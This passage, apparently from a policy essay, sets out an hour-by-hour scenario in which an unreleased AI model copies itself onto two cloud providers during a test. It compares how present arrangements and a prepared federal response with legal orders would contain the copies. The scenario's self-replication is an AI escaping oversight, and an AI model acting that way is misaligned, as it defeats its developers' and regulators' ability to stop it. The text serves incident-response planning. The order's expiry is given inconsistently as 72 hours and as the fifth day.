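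Currently, the developer decides whom to call. In the prepared system, a named federal official would take charge, much as a pre-selected on-scene coordinator does in an oil spill. The companies would already have compared their plans, as they would under Mengesha's proposed registry, and the official would have legal authority to give orders to cloud companies as well as developers.

| Hour | Present arrangements | Prepared system with limits |
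|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model copies itself | The model copies itself |
| 30 | The developer notices and stops the test | The developer notices, stops the test and calls the official |
| 33 | Its staff trace the copies and email both cloud companies | Its staff trace the copies and call contacts at both cloud companies |
| 36 | The first company stops its copies; the second asks for a legal order | The first company stops its copies; the second asks for a legal order |
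| 40 | The developer's lawyers discuss which reporting deadline applies | The official orders the second company to stop the copies but keep the bookings running; the order expires in 72 hours |
| 46 | The second company is still waiting | The second company has moved the bookings to a clean machine and stopped the copies |
| 54 | The developer reports to California, which cannot order a shutdown | The official warns governments in countries the model may have tried to reach |
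| 60 | State and federal officials look for a law they can use | A judge reviews the order and leaves it in force |
| 72 | The copies reach computers abroad | Outside experts have found no other copies but keep searching |

In the prepared system, detection takes 30 hours, attribution 3, the decision 7 and action 6, for a total of 46 hours with 26 to spare. Most of the advantage comes from the order at hour 40, and neither of the main American proposals clearly provides for it. The AI Kill Switch Act targets the company whose system causes the incident, and may not cover an unreleased model. Under California's recommendations, developers would make arrangements with cloud providers, but the state may not be able to give orders to a provider that refuses.

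The result depends on assumptions that could easily be different. If the second cloud company had stopped its copies at hour 36 without an order, present arrangements would have worked too. If the developer had noticed only at hour 71, the prepared system would also have been too late, and the government would have needed help from abroad.

The alarm could also have been false. If the copies were a backup that a researcher had permission to make, the second cloud company has spent a night moving a booking service unnecessarily, and the official has to explain the mistake to the judge. The order expires on the fifth day unless somebody lifts it sooner.
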